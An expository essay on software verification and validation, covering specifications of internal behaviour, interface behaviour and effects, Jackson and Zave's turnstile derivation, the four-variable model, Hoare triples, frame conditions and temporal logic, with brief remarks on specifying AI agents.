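# Specifying Effects or Internal Behaviour in the Verification of Software and AI

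## Verification, validation and three things a specification can describe

A specification states what a system must do. It may be a page of English or a set of logical formulas, and people use it to build and check the system. Verification is checking that a system meets its specification. Validation is checking that the specification, or the finished system, meets its users' actual needs. A system can pass verification and fail validation, a problem that has worried software engineers since at least the 1970s.

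Boehm (1979), an engineer at the American contractor TRW, sorted specifications into three increasingly exact forms in *Software Engineering*, a survey of the field. Informal specifications are ordinary prose, which anybody can read but which two readers will often interpret differently. Formatted specifications follow a standard syntax, so a tool can catch some gaps and contradictions, although a writer can still use a word like "mode" throughout without defining it. Formal specifications are written in mathematical notation with rigorously defined syntax and meaning. They take longer to write and need specialists, and Boehm thought them worth the effort mainly where the requirements are stable and a fault would be intolerable, as in security kernels and nuclear release software.

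### Testing and proof

An engineer tests a program by running it on chosen inputs and comparing each output with the specification. To prove the program correct, the engineer treats the code and the specification as mathematical objects and shows that the code satisfies the specification on every input.

A function that accepts two whole numbers, *a* and *b*, and returns the larger might have a specification with three clauses: the result is at least *a*, it is at least *b*, and it equals one of them. If the computer stores each number in 32 bits, there are 2^64 possible pairs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. A proof needs only two cases, which together cover every pair. If *a* < *b*, the code returns *b*, which satisfies all three clauses. Otherwise it returns *a*, which also satisfies them because *a* ≥ *b*. Real programs have far too many cases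 for a person to keep track of, so engineers use SMT solvers, which search automatically for values that would break a formula, or proof assistants, which check each step of an argument.

*Intent Formalization* (2026), a paper on code written by AI agents, adds runtime checks to these two kinds of evidence. A runtime check compares the program with its specification each time the program runs in real use. It covers inputs that no tester thought of, but only once the program receives them.

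Testing can miss errors because a failure appears only when someone tries an input that causes it. The textbook chapter *Verification and Validation (V&V)* quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who told a conference in 1969 that "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Boehm reported a trial of eight testing and analysis methods on a set of programs containing 28 errors. The best method found 18 errors and the worst found two.

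He was not much more optimistic about proof, from which he expected "considerably less than a full guarantee", partly because other researchers had found mistakes in published proofs. Computers now check the steps, which reduces that worry, but the result still depends on the specification. *claimcheck* (2026), which introduces a tool for comparing formal specifications with the English requirements behind them, gives the example of a specification that requires only that a program's output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this condition, because an empty list has nothing out of order. A verifier will confirm this for every possible input, and its proof will be sound even though the program is useless.

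### Boehm's two questions

Engineers commonly learn the difference between verification and validation as a pair of questions that go back to Boehm. UC Irvine's course slides, *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010), phrase the verification question as "Am I building the product right?" and the validation question as "Am I building the right product?"

The same slides illustrate the gap, apparently by accident. One of their sample requirements is that a train's doors open when the train has stopped, and its success criterion is that the doors open once ground speed equals zero. A controller that does this passes verification, but it would also open the doors when the train halts in a tunnel between stations. Testing against the criterion would never expose this mistake, so someone also has to ask whether the criterion itself is right.

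Boehm thought a software engineer's responsibility went beyond turning an arbitrary set of specifications into a correct program. The engineer must also help arrive at appropriate specifications and make sure the result is useful. He described an order-processing project whose programmers did a beautiful job of structured programming but spent too little effort on what the system as a whole was for. The result was less efficient, more error-prone and more frustrating than the earlier manual procedure.

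The terms "verification" and "validation" do not always match the two questions. In the definitions that Boehm published in 1984, which UC Irvine reproduces, validation means evaluating the finished software for compliance with "software requirements". If "requirements" here means a written document, then validation compares the software with that document and does not test whether it is the right product. *Verification and Validation (V&V)* identifies a similar shift in meaning in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. Under that standard, validation means demonstrating that a system meets its safety requirements specification, which is close to what many engineers would call verification. The chapter adds that the standard vocabulary has no term for software that fulfils its specification but acts inappropriately in circumstances the specification did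 not cover.

Armstrong (2011), in *Validation*, compared several American agencies' definitions of the term. NASA's guidebook defined validation as assuring that a system accomplishes its purpose. The Federal Aviation Administration's manual confined it to assuring that the requirements are correct and complete, and the health department's guide defined it as checking that a product conforms with the client's requirements. Armstrong believed this confusion led engineers to lose sight of the real world during development. In one of his examples, engineers were validating a requirement that set a maximum time for delivering a message. They discussed whether it conflicted with another requirement that allowed some data to go missing, since a lost message never arrives. They did not consider whether the time limit made any difference to operations.

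Machine learning has added another meaning of "validation". Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”*, read 201 papers on deep learning for medical imaging. Of these, 118 used the word for tuning a model during development, 74 for testing the completed model, and nine for both. "Validated" in such a paper may therefore mean that somebody measured how well the finished system diagnoses patients, or only that its developers adjusted its settings.

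Practitioners do not always try to keep verification and validation separate. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, from a review of the Space Shuttle's software, describes them as combining the two in one effort to make sure the software works. Theorists have not settled how the two are related either, and *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation* (2025) still asks whether they overlap, exclude each other, or whether one is part of the other. Anyone who finds either word in a safety document therefore has to check what was compared with what.

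### Internal behaviour, interface behaviour and effects

What people need from a system usually lies outside the computer, so it helps to be exact about where the outside begins. Call the computer and its software the machine. Call everything the machine acts on, including devices, people and other systems, the environment. A specification, in the wide sense that the authors above give the word, can then describe any of three things. Internal behaviour is the steps and states inside the machine, which nothing outside it can observe directly. Interface behaviour is the inputs the machine receives and the outputs it gives, as they appear at its boundary with the environment. An effect is a condition of the environment that the machine helps to bring about, keep or prevent. (In a stricter usage, only a statement about interface behaviour counts as a specification, and a statement of the wanted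 effect is a requirement.)

A thermostat shows how far apart these can be. A sensor on the wall sends a temperature reading, *r*, to a small computer, which can send a heater the command to switch on. The actual temperature of the room is *T*. Here are three statements that an engineer might want to hold:

1. Internal behaviour: the code compares the stored reading with 19 and gets the answer right.
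2. Interface behaviour: whenever *r* < 19, the machine switches the heater on, by sending it the command.
3. Effect: the room stays at 19 degrees or above, so that *T* ≥ 19 at all times.

A programmer could prove the first from the code alone, and the second from the code plus some facts about how the machine reads its input and drives its output. But *T* appears in neither. Drawing a conclusion about the room from a rule about readings and commands requires facts about the room itself, which engineers call domain assumptions.

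Suppose the sensor hangs beside a radiator, where the air is at 22 degrees, while the far side of the room is at 16. The sensor reads 22, the code compares the reading correctly, the machine rightly sends no command, and the person working by the far wall is cold. Suppose instead that the sensor is well placed but a window is open in January. The sensor accurately reads 14, the code compares the reading correctly, the machine sends the command, and the heater runs at full power, but the heat leaves through the window as fast as it arrives. In both situations the first two statements are true and the third is false. Moving the sensor would fix the first problem and shutting the window would fix the second, with no change to the code.

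The rule is slightly wrong even when nothing in the room is faulty. An accurate sensor reads below 19 only when the air around it is already below 19, so the command always comes a little late and the temperature dips below the limit. Raising the threshold to 20 would probably fix this. Proving that the machine obeys the original rule would not reveal the problem, because the machine does obey it.

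A later statement can also be true when an earlier one is false. In July, with the room at 26 degrees, the third is true however badly the code compares numbers. If a programmer replaced the comparison with a table listing the right command for every possible reading, the second statement would still be true but the first would not, and nobody could tell from outside the machine.

### The price of specifying effects

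Specifying the effect people want is not always the best choice, because statements about effects are often hard to check. Boehm's 1979 survey takes an example from a 1961 paper, the specification that "The program shall satisfactorily process all input traffic presented to it". No contractor could ever demonstrate that a program meets this requirement. *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering* (Boehm, 1983) sets vague requirements beside testable replacements. It replaces "Accuracy shall be sufficient to support mission planning" with numerical limits on the error in position, along the orbit and off it, and "real-time response" with limits of two seconds for one type of query, ten seconds for another and two minutes for a third.

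These are clear improvements for testers. But the first replacement also changes the requirement from an effect, that people can plan missions, to a pair of figures for the machine's output. Somebody must have judged that those figures are good enough for planning, but that judgement does not appear in the specification.

Effects also depend on things that the machine does not control. No program can keep a room at 19 degrees if the window is open and the heater is too small. A specification of an effect can also be incomplete, like any other specification. For example, a machine that never turns the heater off might satisfy *T* ≥ 19 with the room at 35 degrees and a high heating bill. Specifying effects therefore does not remove the need for validation.

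Some advice on AI-written software deals only with the interface. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that a specification describe what an agent does, not how it does it. Its method for finding ambiguities is to give the specification to two engineers, or two language models, and check whether the resulting programs agree on externally visible behaviour such as commands and output format. This is a sensible test of clarity, but it doesn't show whether the specification was the right one, since two thermostats can agree on every command and still both leave the room cold.

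The distance between interface and effect is larger for an AI agent than for a thermostat, whose engineer can write down most of what matters about a room. An agent may send messages, edit files and spend money, using many different tools in settings that nobody listed beforehand. Its outputs are calls to those tools, and the same call to delete a file can be routine cleanup or a disaster, depending on what was in the file and who else relied on it. Researchers, companies and government institutes met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. In their consensus, they treated specifying the desired behaviour and validating that it is desirable as one task, and verifying that a system meets its specification as another. They judged it fundamentally challenging to validate that a specification fits the effects that people want for society.

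Anyone writing a specification, whether for a thermostat or an AI agent, has to decide whether it should describe the code, the system's effects on the world, or something in between. Which should it describe, and what are the drawbacks of each choice?

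## Requirements about the world and specifications of the machine

Michael Jackson, a software consultant in London, and Pamela Zave, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, worked out an answer in a series of papers in the 1990s. They argued that a customer's requirement should describe only the environment. The programmer should get a specification, which is narrower and describes what the machine does at its boundary, and facts about the environment should connect the specification to the requirement. Zave later wrote that in requirements, the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing". *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997) gives the fullest account of their view. Universities still teach from it, and *Terminology*, a handout for a requirements course at the University of Waterloo, reproduces its definitions.

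*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) works through a complete example, a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The hardware is already chosen and has a rotating barrier, a coin slot and an electrical connection. The job is to write the software that controls it. When a visitor pushes the barrier to an intermediate position, it keeps turning by itself and nudges the visitor into the zoo. A lock can stop the barrier from reaching that position. The customer wants nobody to enter without paying and anybody who has paid to be able to enter.

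### Designations, shared events and control

The first step is to fix what the words refer to. A designation pairs a formal term with an informal description that lets people recognise the thing in the world. For example, Push(*e*) is true if event *e* consists of somebody moving the barrier as far as the intermediate position, and false otherwise. The turnstile needs five designations.

| Event | What happens | Shared with the machine? | Which side controls it |
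|---|---|---|---|
| Push | A visitor pushes the barrier to its intermediate position | Yes | Environment |
| Enter | A visitor pushes the barrier fully home and gets into the zoo | No | Environment |
| Coin | A valid coin goes into the slot | Yes | Environment |
| Lock | The turnstile receives a locking signal | Yes | Machine |
| Unlock | The turnstile receives an unlocking signal | Yes | Machine |

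Every term that is not designated must be defined using terms that are. Choosing which terms to designate is harder than it looks. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gave the example of an airline system, where the seemingly basic term "flight" leaves it unclear whether a cancelled flight counts and whether two legs flown by different planes are one flight or two. He preferred to designate planes, take-offs and landings, which people can recognise reliably, and to define a "trip" as a take-off followed by the same plane's next landing.

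He also thought that a missing designation had contributed to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control panel indicator showed a valve as shut when it was open. The indicator responded to the current in the electromagnet that worked the valve. With no explicit account of what "valve shut" meant, the designers could easily confuse the state of the current with the position of the valve.

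An event is shared if it happens in both the machine and the environment. The turnstile sends the machine a signal for each push and each coin, but not when a visitor enters. The machine must also be able to distinguish shared events from one another. If the turnstile sent the same signal for a coin and a push, the machine would detect both but could not determine which had happened.

Treating an event as shared is a simplification. Jackson and Zave ignored the time a signal takes to travel along the wire, but said they would treat the wire as part of the environment if the delay mattered. Their designation of Coin refers to a valid coin, so treating Coin as a shared event also assumes that the slot recognises valid coins perfectly. If a metal washer triggers the slot, the machine will count a payment that nobody made.

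Control means the power to start an event spontaneously, and in this account each event is controlled by either the environment or the machine, never both. The environment controls pushes and coin insertions, because neither will happen if no visitors come to the zoo, whatever the machine does. The machine can still prevent some events that the environment controls. It can prevent a push by locking the barrier, but it cannot prevent the insertion of a coin.

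### Wishes and facts

Jackson and Zave borrowed two terms from grammar to distinguish requirements from domain assumptions. Requirements are optative statements, which express wishes about the environment that the machine is supposed to make true. Domain assumptions are indicative statements, which express facts about the environment that hold whatever the machine does.

The wording of a sentence does not show whether it states a wish or a fact. "Entries never exceed payments" is a wish before the zoo's turnstile is working and, if all goes well, a fact afterwards. Jackson and Zave therefore labelled each statement as one or the other, so that nobody would have to rewrite it later.

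The facts concern the environment as it will be once the machine is installed, which may differ from the environment the engineer can inspect beforehand. Jackson warned that traffic patterns and people's habits under a new system are notoriously hard to predict, and that a wrong prediction leaves the engineer with a false assumption.

For the turnstile, the engineer can rely on three facts:

- **W1.** Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push.
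- **W2.** As long as Unlock and Lock signals alternate, starting with Unlock, a visitor can push the barrier only after an Unlock and before the next Lock.
- **W3.** At least 750 milliseconds pass between a push and the entry that follows it, because of hydraulic damping, and at least 10 milliseconds between that entry and the next push.

Anyone could refute these by watching the turnstile, for example by seeing two pushes in a row without an entry between them. The case where the mechanism receives two Lock signals in a row is left out of W2 on purpose, because nobody knows what the mechanism would do. It might ignore the second signal, jam or break.

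### When a requirement counts as a specification

A specification, in Jackson and Zave's strict sense, is a requirement that a programmer can implement without knowing anything more about the environment. They gave three rules for telling whether a requirement qualifies:

(a) It mentions only phenomena that the environment shares with the machine.

(b) It constrains only phenomena that the machine controls.

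(c) It states each constraint in terms of what has already happened, so that the machine never has to reason about the future.

Write Enter#, Push# and Coin# for the number of events of each kind so far. The customer's first wish becomes

**R1.** At all times, Enter# ≤ Coin#.

It does not say that payments and entries must alternate, because that would inconvenience a teacher who pays for a whole class at once.

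R1 breaks all three rules. It mentions entries, which the machine cannot detect. One way to satisfy it is to make people insert coins, which the machine cannot control. It also covers every future moment, so a machine deciding whether to send a signal would have to work out what might happen afterwards.

The second wish is harder to write down. Taken literally, a guarantee that everyone who pays gets in is impossible to implement, because a police cordon or a slow queue could keep people out. Jackson and Zave settled for an informal version:

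**R2.** If Enter# < Coin#, the machine will not prevent another entry.

### Deriving the turnstile's specification

The derivation replaces everything in R1 and R2 that the machine cannot detect or control with things that it can, starting with entries. By W1, each entry follows its own push and no second push can come in between, so Push# − 1 ≤ Enter# ≤ Push#. The machine can therefore ensure that Enter# ≤ Coin# by ensuring that Push# ≤ Coin#.

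This condition is stricter than the customer's requirement, R1, which would permit a visitor to push first and drop in a coin before the barrier finished turning. The machine cannot allow this because, once a visitor has pushed, it cannot stop the entry or force the visitor to pay.

"Push# never exceeds Coin#" is still a statement about all future moments. To satisfy rule (c), the engineer turns it into an instruction about the present: when the two counts are equal, prevent another push until another coin arrives. W2 supplies the means, since visitors cannot push a locked barrier. But W2 holds only while the signals alternate, so the specification has to begin by guaranteeing that they do:

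- **S1.** Unlock and Lock signals alternate, starting with Unlock.
- **S2.** If the barrier is locked and Push# = Coin#, the machine does not unlock it.
- **S3.** If the barrier is unlocked and Push# < Coin#, the machine does not lock it.

S2 protects the zoo and S3 protects visitors who have paid. Neither is enough, because a machine that never sent any signal would satisfy all three clauses while keeping everyone out. The machine must also act, and act soon enough:

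- **S4.** If the barrier is locked and Push# < Coin#, the machine unlocks it within 250 milliseconds.
- **S5.** If the barrier is unlocked and Push# = Coin#, the machine locks it within 760 milliseconds.

The 250 milliseconds is a judgement about how long a paying visitor should have to wait. The 760 comes from W3, because 750 plus 10 is the shortest possible time between one push and the next.

When the first visitor inserts a coin, the counts are one coin and no pushes, so the machine unlocks the barrier within a quarter of a second. The visitor's push makes the counts equal, and the machine then has 760 milliseconds to lock the barrier again. If the next visitor inserts a coin after 400 milliseconds, coins again outnumber pushes, and under S3 the machine must not lock the barrier. A machine that waits for most of the permitted time will therefore lock and unlock less often than one that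 reacts at once, which is why Jackson and Zave preferred it. If a teacher inserts 20 coins, the barrier stays unlocked for 20 pushes.

All five clauses mention only signals and counts of shared events, so a programmer could implement them without knowing that the machine stands at the entrance to a zoo. The engineer must prove that W1 to W3 and S1 to S5 together imply R1 and R2. Jackson and Zave admitted that their own steps were "somewhat too informal to constitute a proof", mainly because they had passed over some details about pushes and entries when dealing with R2.

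Another weakness of R2 is that it became exact only when they rewrote it in terms of locks and counts, as part of the specification. They remarked that many requirements seem hard to formalise purely in terms of what matters to the customer. Such a requirement has no independent formula to compare the specification with, so somebody has to read S3 and S4 and judge whether they capture what it means not to obstruct a paying visitor.

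### The general form

The turnstile is one case of a general relationship, which Jackson and Zave wrote with *E* for the environment's properties and which Jackson later wrote with *W*:

*W*, *S* ⊢ *R*

The symbol ⊢ means that *R* follows by proof from the statements on its left. Many authors write *W* ∧ *S* ⇒ *R*, or "*W* and *S* together imply *R*". Jackson insisted on proof because an implication might be true only because of a fact about the environment that nobody had written down. If the engineer can derive *R* from *W* and *S* alone, *W* contains every fact about the environment that the argument needs.

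His example of a lift shows how much can depend on *W*. The requirement is that the car stops level with the floor, but the machine can't directly observe or set the car's position. It can only switch the motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor. According to *W*, the sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor switches off. A machine that switches off the motor as soon as the sensor comes on will therefore stop the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If wear in the winding gear lengthened the stopping distance to 10 inches, the same program would stop the car 1.75 inches above the floor.

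Some requirements have no specification. Jackson imagined a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment cannot detect who pressed a button or who left, so no program could do this. The customer would have to change the environment, perhaps by adding cameras or personal cards.

Jackson and Zave, with Carl Gunter and Elsa Gunter, later condensed the account into *A reference model for requirements and specifications* (2000). It adds the program, *P*, and the computer that runs it, here called *C*. A second proof then has to show that *C* and *P* together imply *S*. Together, the two proofs show that the program, on that computer and in that environment, brings about *R*. The specification is the only statement that appears in both proofs, so people who understand zoos or lifts can work on the first while programmers work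 on the second.

The reference model also has two consistency conditions. The domain assumptions must not contradict one another, and whatever the environment does within the limits of *W*, the machine must be able to satisfy *S*. Without the second condition, an engineer could propose the specification "leave the barrier unlocked, and a coin drops before every push", which together with W1 implies R1. But *W* permits a visitor to push an unlocked barrier without paying, and no signal from the machine can then make the specification true.

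### False and contradictory assumptions

An implication does not establish its conclusion when its premise is false. If W3 is wrong because the damping fluid has leaked and visitors can push twice in half a second, people get into the zoo for free even though the proof about the turnstile remains valid. Checking the program or the proof will not reveal the mistake.

Axel van Lamsweerde's review of Jackson's work, *From Worlds to Machines*, gave a more realistic example. A car's software must release the handbrake when the driver wants to start moving. The software cannot detect what a driver wants, so the engineer assumes that drivers press the accelerator exactly when they want to start, and that engine speed rises exactly when they press it. Given these assumptions, and two more about the accuracy of the sensor and the brake control, the software should release the brake when engine speed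 rises. But engine speed also rises when the air conditioning comes on. The software would then release the brake of a parked car whose driver did not want to move, even though it met its specification. Van Lamsweerde traced an Airbus A320 accident at Warsaw to what may have been a similar false assumption, about wheels turning on a wet runway.

His method for finding such errors is to suppose that each doubtful assumption is false and ask what could make it so. Here that quickly leads to the air conditioning. The engineer can then change the requirement or use a separate button to release the brake. But the method depends on somebody doubting the right assumption, and an engineer designing a handbrake may not think of air conditioning.

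Contradictory assumptions in *W* are worse than a weak specification because they let every program through, not just some useless ones. Suppose one engineer records W3 and another, working from a video of a busy Sunday, records that two visitors once pushed within 500 milliseconds of each other. These statements contradict each other, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. An engineer could then prove R1 even for a machine that leaves the barrier unlocked all day. This is why van Lamsweerde requires that the specifications, assumptions and domain properties not only imply the requirement but also be compatible with each other.

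Jackson (2006) was more pessimistic still in his conference slides, *Testing the Machine In the World*. He held that formal reasoning about the physical world can lead from true premises to false conclusions, because the terms in those premises only approximate what they describe. He also suggested that a large system may need several versions of *W*. The part of a lift's software that answers calls can rely on working equipment, while the part that keeps passengers safe has to allow for a snapped cable or a stuck sensor. Each *W* then becomes a condition that one component relies on, rather than an assertion about how the lift will always behave.

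### The four-variable model

David Parnas and Jan Madey independently developed a second formulation, which they published in 1995. It has four kinds of quantity, each of which varies over time. Monitored quantities, *m*, are conditions in the environment that the system should respond to. Controlled quantities, *c*, are conditions that it should affect. Inputs, *i*, and outputs, *o*, are the values that the software reads and writes. Five relations connect them:

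- NAT(*m*, *c*): the combinations that nature permits.
- REQ(*m*, *c*): the combinations that the customer will accept.
- IN(*m*, *i*): how the sensors turn monitored quantities into inputs.
- OUT(*o*, *c*): how the actuators turn outputs into controlled quantities.
- SOF(*i*, *o*): what the software does.

The software is acceptable if, for all values of *m*, *i*, *o* and *c*,

NAT ∧ IN ∧ SOF ∧ OUT ⇒ REQ.

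This is *W*, *S* ⊢ *R* with the assumptions *W* divided into NAT, IN and OUT. SOF corresponds to *S*, and REQ to *R*. As van Lamsweerde pointed out, the machine here is only the software, and the sensors and actuators belong to the environment. The division is useful because it forces the engineer to write down separately what the devices do, which is easy to forget, as Jackson and Zave's coin slot example shows.

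For the thermostat, let *m* be the temperature of the room, *i* the stored reading, *o* the command and *c* the output of the heater, and let REQ require the heater to run whenever the room is below 19 degrees. If the sensor is beside the radiator, an accurate IN pairs a cold room with a warm reading, so REQ is false and the acceptance condition exposes the fault. But if the engineer assumed that the reading always equals the room's temperature, the condition holds under that assumption even though the room is still cold.

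The open window is a different problem, because the heater runs exactly as REQ demands. REQ describes the heater's behaviour, but the person in the room cared about warmth. To catch this, the engineer would also have to treat the room's temperature as a controlled quantity and include facts about heat loss and windows in NAT. The four-variable model can be used to check a requirement stated at any distance from the software, but the engineer has to choose that distance.

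### From the turnstile to the zoo's profits

That choice of distance leads to a familiar complaint about requirements, that one person's "what" is another person's "how". The zoo controls the turnstile to admit or exclude visitors, admits those who pay to make a profit, and makes a profit to enrich the company that owns it. Jackson and Zave asked whether a developer who followed this reasoning might legitimately recommend free entry, or selling the zoo and redeveloping the land. If every effect is a means to some further effect, the instruction to specify effects seems to have no stopping point.

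Their reply was that the designations stop the regress. Once the engineer has listed Push, Enter, Coin, Lock and Unlock, the requirement is about those events, and nobody can discuss profits without adding a new term. Engineers likewise draw the boundary between machine and environment for each project, and it stays fixed within that project. Jackson noted that for the developers of an operating system's kernel, the other programs on the same computer are part of the environment.

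This answers the charge of vagueness well, but it does not show that they drew the line in the right place. By designation, an Enter event happens when a visitor pushes the barrier all the way, so somebody who climbs the fence has not "entered" and is no counterexample to R1. The zoo would probably say that the climber had entered. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) move the turnstile to a public park in their course slides, *A reference model for requirements engineering*. They had to assume separately that the fence is too tall to jump and too deep to burrow under. They also pointed out that a city could collect the same fee without a turnstile, using ticket sellers or armed guards.

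Engineers can also make the higher purposes part of the argument. Godfrey and colleagues add a layer of goals, *G*, above *R*, and require that *R* imply *G*. Van Lamsweerde chains several such steps, each with its own assumptions, and proposes limiting the highest goal to one that the people, devices and software in the system can achieve together. The zoo's profits are then out of scope because they also depend on the weather and on what else families can do on a Sunday. Admitting only those who pay is in scope if the system includes the fence and someone to look after it.

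Van Lamsweerde conceded that the scope is often hard to settle. Engineers rarely know the machine's boundary when they start, because different designs automate different things, and a problem such as the air conditioning can come from outside any sensible scope. Requirements are still meaningful despite the regress, but somebody with authority over the project has to choose where it ends. Jackson and Zave gave that authority to the customer. If the customer chooses badly, the turnstile will do what they asked but the zoo will still lose money.

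### What a builder can answer for

Edsger Dijkstra wanted the specification to act as a "firewall" between two problems. The correctness problem is how to build something that meets the specification, which mathematics can settle. The pleasantness problem is whether anyone would like the result, which calls for psychology and experiment. A programmer controls only the program, so on this view it makes no sense to hold programmers responsible for whether a statement about visitors, traffic or the weather is true.

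Much of Jackson and Zave's account is consistent with his view. Rules (a) to (c) are meant to ensure that a specification requires nothing outside the machine's control. In his 1997 paper, Jackson considered it an advantage that programmers could reason about their software without mentioning the environment or the customer's requirement.

Jackson later came to think that this separation breaks down in larger systems. *What can we expect from program verification?* (Jackson, 2006) compares two sets of traffic lights. At a simple crossroads, the specification is short and clear: the two directions take turns, green never shows in both, and all the lights stay red for a pause. At a junction of many roads with pedestrian crossings, request buttons and sensors under the tarmac, a specification written purely as signals in and signals out would be "unmanageably complex and humanly unintelligible".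 A particular delay might be based on how fast pedestrians walk over one crossing, and a reader who saw only the signals could not tell whether the delay was right.

He also argued that the restriction is unnecessary. Engineers can write formal, if imperfect, descriptions of the roads and the traffic and give them to the same tools that check the program. The four-variable model is one way to do this. Another is to add variables to the program's text to represent conditions in the world, such as the position of a lift, along with axioms about how each of the program's actions changes them.

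Jackson, in *Engineering and Software Engineering*, went further and called a clean separation between the behaviour of the software and that of the world "simply impossible" for systems of this kind. That seems too strong, since the turnstile's five clauses, which he helped to write, are a clean separation. The junction shows that people may be unable to write or judge a specification without knowing about the environment, but it does not rule out a programmer proving a program correct against the finished specification. Dijkstra's firewall can still divide up the proof, though a firm that relied on it would need somebody working just as carefully on the other side.

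The remaining objection is about who is responsible for *W*. Van Lamsweerde distinguished two kinds of assumption that an engineer might hand to somebody else. A hypothesis describes the environment, for example that nobody uses the handbrake below −50 degrees, and an expert can check whether it is reasonable. An expectation prescribes what people or devices must do, for example that drivers press the accelerator when they want to start. The machine cannot enforce an expectation, so somebody may have to write procedures and train people to follow them.

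Engineers can sometimes remove the need for an assumption by extending the machine. Godfrey and colleagues' traffic lights prevent collisions only if drivers obey them, so they suggested steel walls that rise from the road when the light turns red, or lights that control the cars by radio. Either would still depend on the power supply and on working hardware. A cheaper measure is a backup battery that keeps the lights flashing red in all directions during a power cut, but it too relies on drivers to stop. Engineers have to weigh how likely each assumption is to fail, and how much harm that would do, against the price of protecting people from the failure.

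Jackson did not think that limited control excused engineers from responsibility. Early pendulum clocks ran fast in winter and slow in summer because the pendulum changed length with the temperature. Clockmakers could not control the temperature, but they designed a pendulum that compensated for it rather than specifying that the clocks were only for use at certain temperatures. A software supplier may still reasonably sign a contract that covers only *S*. But if the contract makes nobody responsible for *W*, the supplier can prove that the program is correct and the customer can show that the requirement was clear, though neither has agreed to check whether the sensor is next to the radiator.

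## What formal specification languages describe

Jackson and Zave wrote the turnstile's clauses in a mix of English and arithmetic. An engineer who wants a computer to check the proof needs a formal specification language. Most of these languages can describe internal behaviour, interface behaviour or effects, depending on what the variables stand for, but they make some of these much easier to describe than others.

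### Before and after

In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation that many later languages build on. A Hoare triple joins a program to two statements about its variables:

{precondition} program {postcondition}

It means that if the precondition is true when the program starts, the postcondition will be true when the program finishes. (Hoare himself put the braces around the program.)

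His example divides *x* by *y* using repeated subtraction. The program copies *x* into *r* and sets *q* to 0. While *y* ≤ *r*, it subtracts *y* from *r* and adds 1 to *q*. If *x* is 7 and *y* is 2, *r* goes from 7 to 5 to 3 to 1, and *q* ends at 3. The postcondition is that *r* < *y* and *x* = *r* + *y* × *q*, which makes *q* the quotient and *r* the remainder. The precondition is "true", so the triple covers every pair of non-negative whole numbers.

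The possible inputs include pairs where *y* is 0. The program never stops on these, because subtracting zero leaves *r* unchanged. The triple is still true, since it concerns only runs that finish. Hoare pointed this out, and engineers who also need to know that the program stops prove that separately.

A Hoare triple for a whole function, whose variables are the inputs and the result, describes interface behaviour without specifying how the function computes the result. Assertions that programmers attach to points in the middle of a program describe internal behaviour. Hoare thought the most important property of a program was its effect, whether it accomplished its user's intentions. His method could prove this only if somebody could express those intentions as statements about the program's variables, and a thermostat's code, for example, has no variable for the warmth of the room.

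### Completing the specification of sorting

Triples make it easy to omit a requirement. Suppose the postcondition for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. Given [3, 1, 2], a program could satisfy it by returning the empty list, as in the *claimcheck* example, or [5, 6].

The missing clause requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input, with every value occurring exactly as often in one as in the other. If it required only that the same values appear, a program could turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. With both clauses, the only acceptable output for [3, 1, 2] is [1, 2, 3], and the programmer can use any method to produce it.

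The two clauses fully determine the output when the items are plain numbers, but may not when they are records. If a clinic sorts its patients by surname, two patients called Smith can come out in either order, which matters only if staff rely on the earlier arrival staying first.

### Saying what must not change

Hoare's division example has a similar gap. A program can satisfy his postcondition by overwriting the user's numbers, setting *x* to 0 and *y* to 1, and setting both *q* and *r* to 0, because 0 < 1 and 0 = 0 + 1 × 0. Hoare described his formula as necessary for correctness but not sufficient.

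A frame condition closes this gap by stating what the program must not change. In the Vienna Development Method (VDM), a long-established approach to formal specification, the specification lists which variables an operation may only read and which it may also write. Making *x* and *y* read-only rules out the cheat. In TLA+, a language that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport designed for systems with many things happening at once, the specification has to state that a variable keeps its old value, because any value is acceptable if the formula for a step doesn't mention the variable's new value.

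People rarely spell out in informal instructions that anything the instructions don't change stays as it was. Marron and Harel (2025), in *A Specification's Realm*, studied what somebody needs to know to carry out an algorithm written in English or pseudocode, and found that this was one of the unstated rules.

A frame condition protects only what the specification names. Making *x* and *y* read-only does not protect a file on the same disk if the specification doesn't mention it, and this becomes a much bigger problem with the side effects of AI agents.

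### Runs that never end

A turnstile's software should never finish, so a condition on its final state cannot specify it. In *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, Lamport (2025) treats a run as a sequence of states, each of which gives a value to every variable. A specification is a formula that is true of the permitted runs. Its author usually writes it as a state machine, which consists of a condition on the starting state and a condition on each step from one state to the next.

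A formula that specifies a program doesn't have to be executable. Surfing Complexity's *You can specify even when you can't implement* (2024) gives a TLA+ specification for a program that solves the twin prime conjecture, which holds that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. One can write this specification without knowing how to solve the conjecture.

To describe whole runs, authors use temporal logic, which *Decomposing Specifications of Concurrent Systems* credits Pnueli with first applying to programs that do several things at once. It adds two symbols to ordinary logic, □ for "always" and ◇ for "now or at some later time". Here is one formula about the turnstile and one about the thermostat:

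- □(Push# ≤ Coin#). At every moment, there have been no more pushes than coins.
- □(*r* < 19 ⇒ ◇ *on*). Whenever the reading is below 19, the machine sends the heater command then or at some later time.

The turnstile formula is a safety property. A run satisfies a safety property exactly when every finite beginning of the run does, so any violation occurs at an identifiable moment. The thermostat formula is a liveness property, meaning that any finite beginning can continue in a way that satisfies it. If the thermostat has not responded to a cold reading for a week, an observer still cannot show that it has broken the formula, because the command might come on the eighth day. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved that every condition on single runs is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

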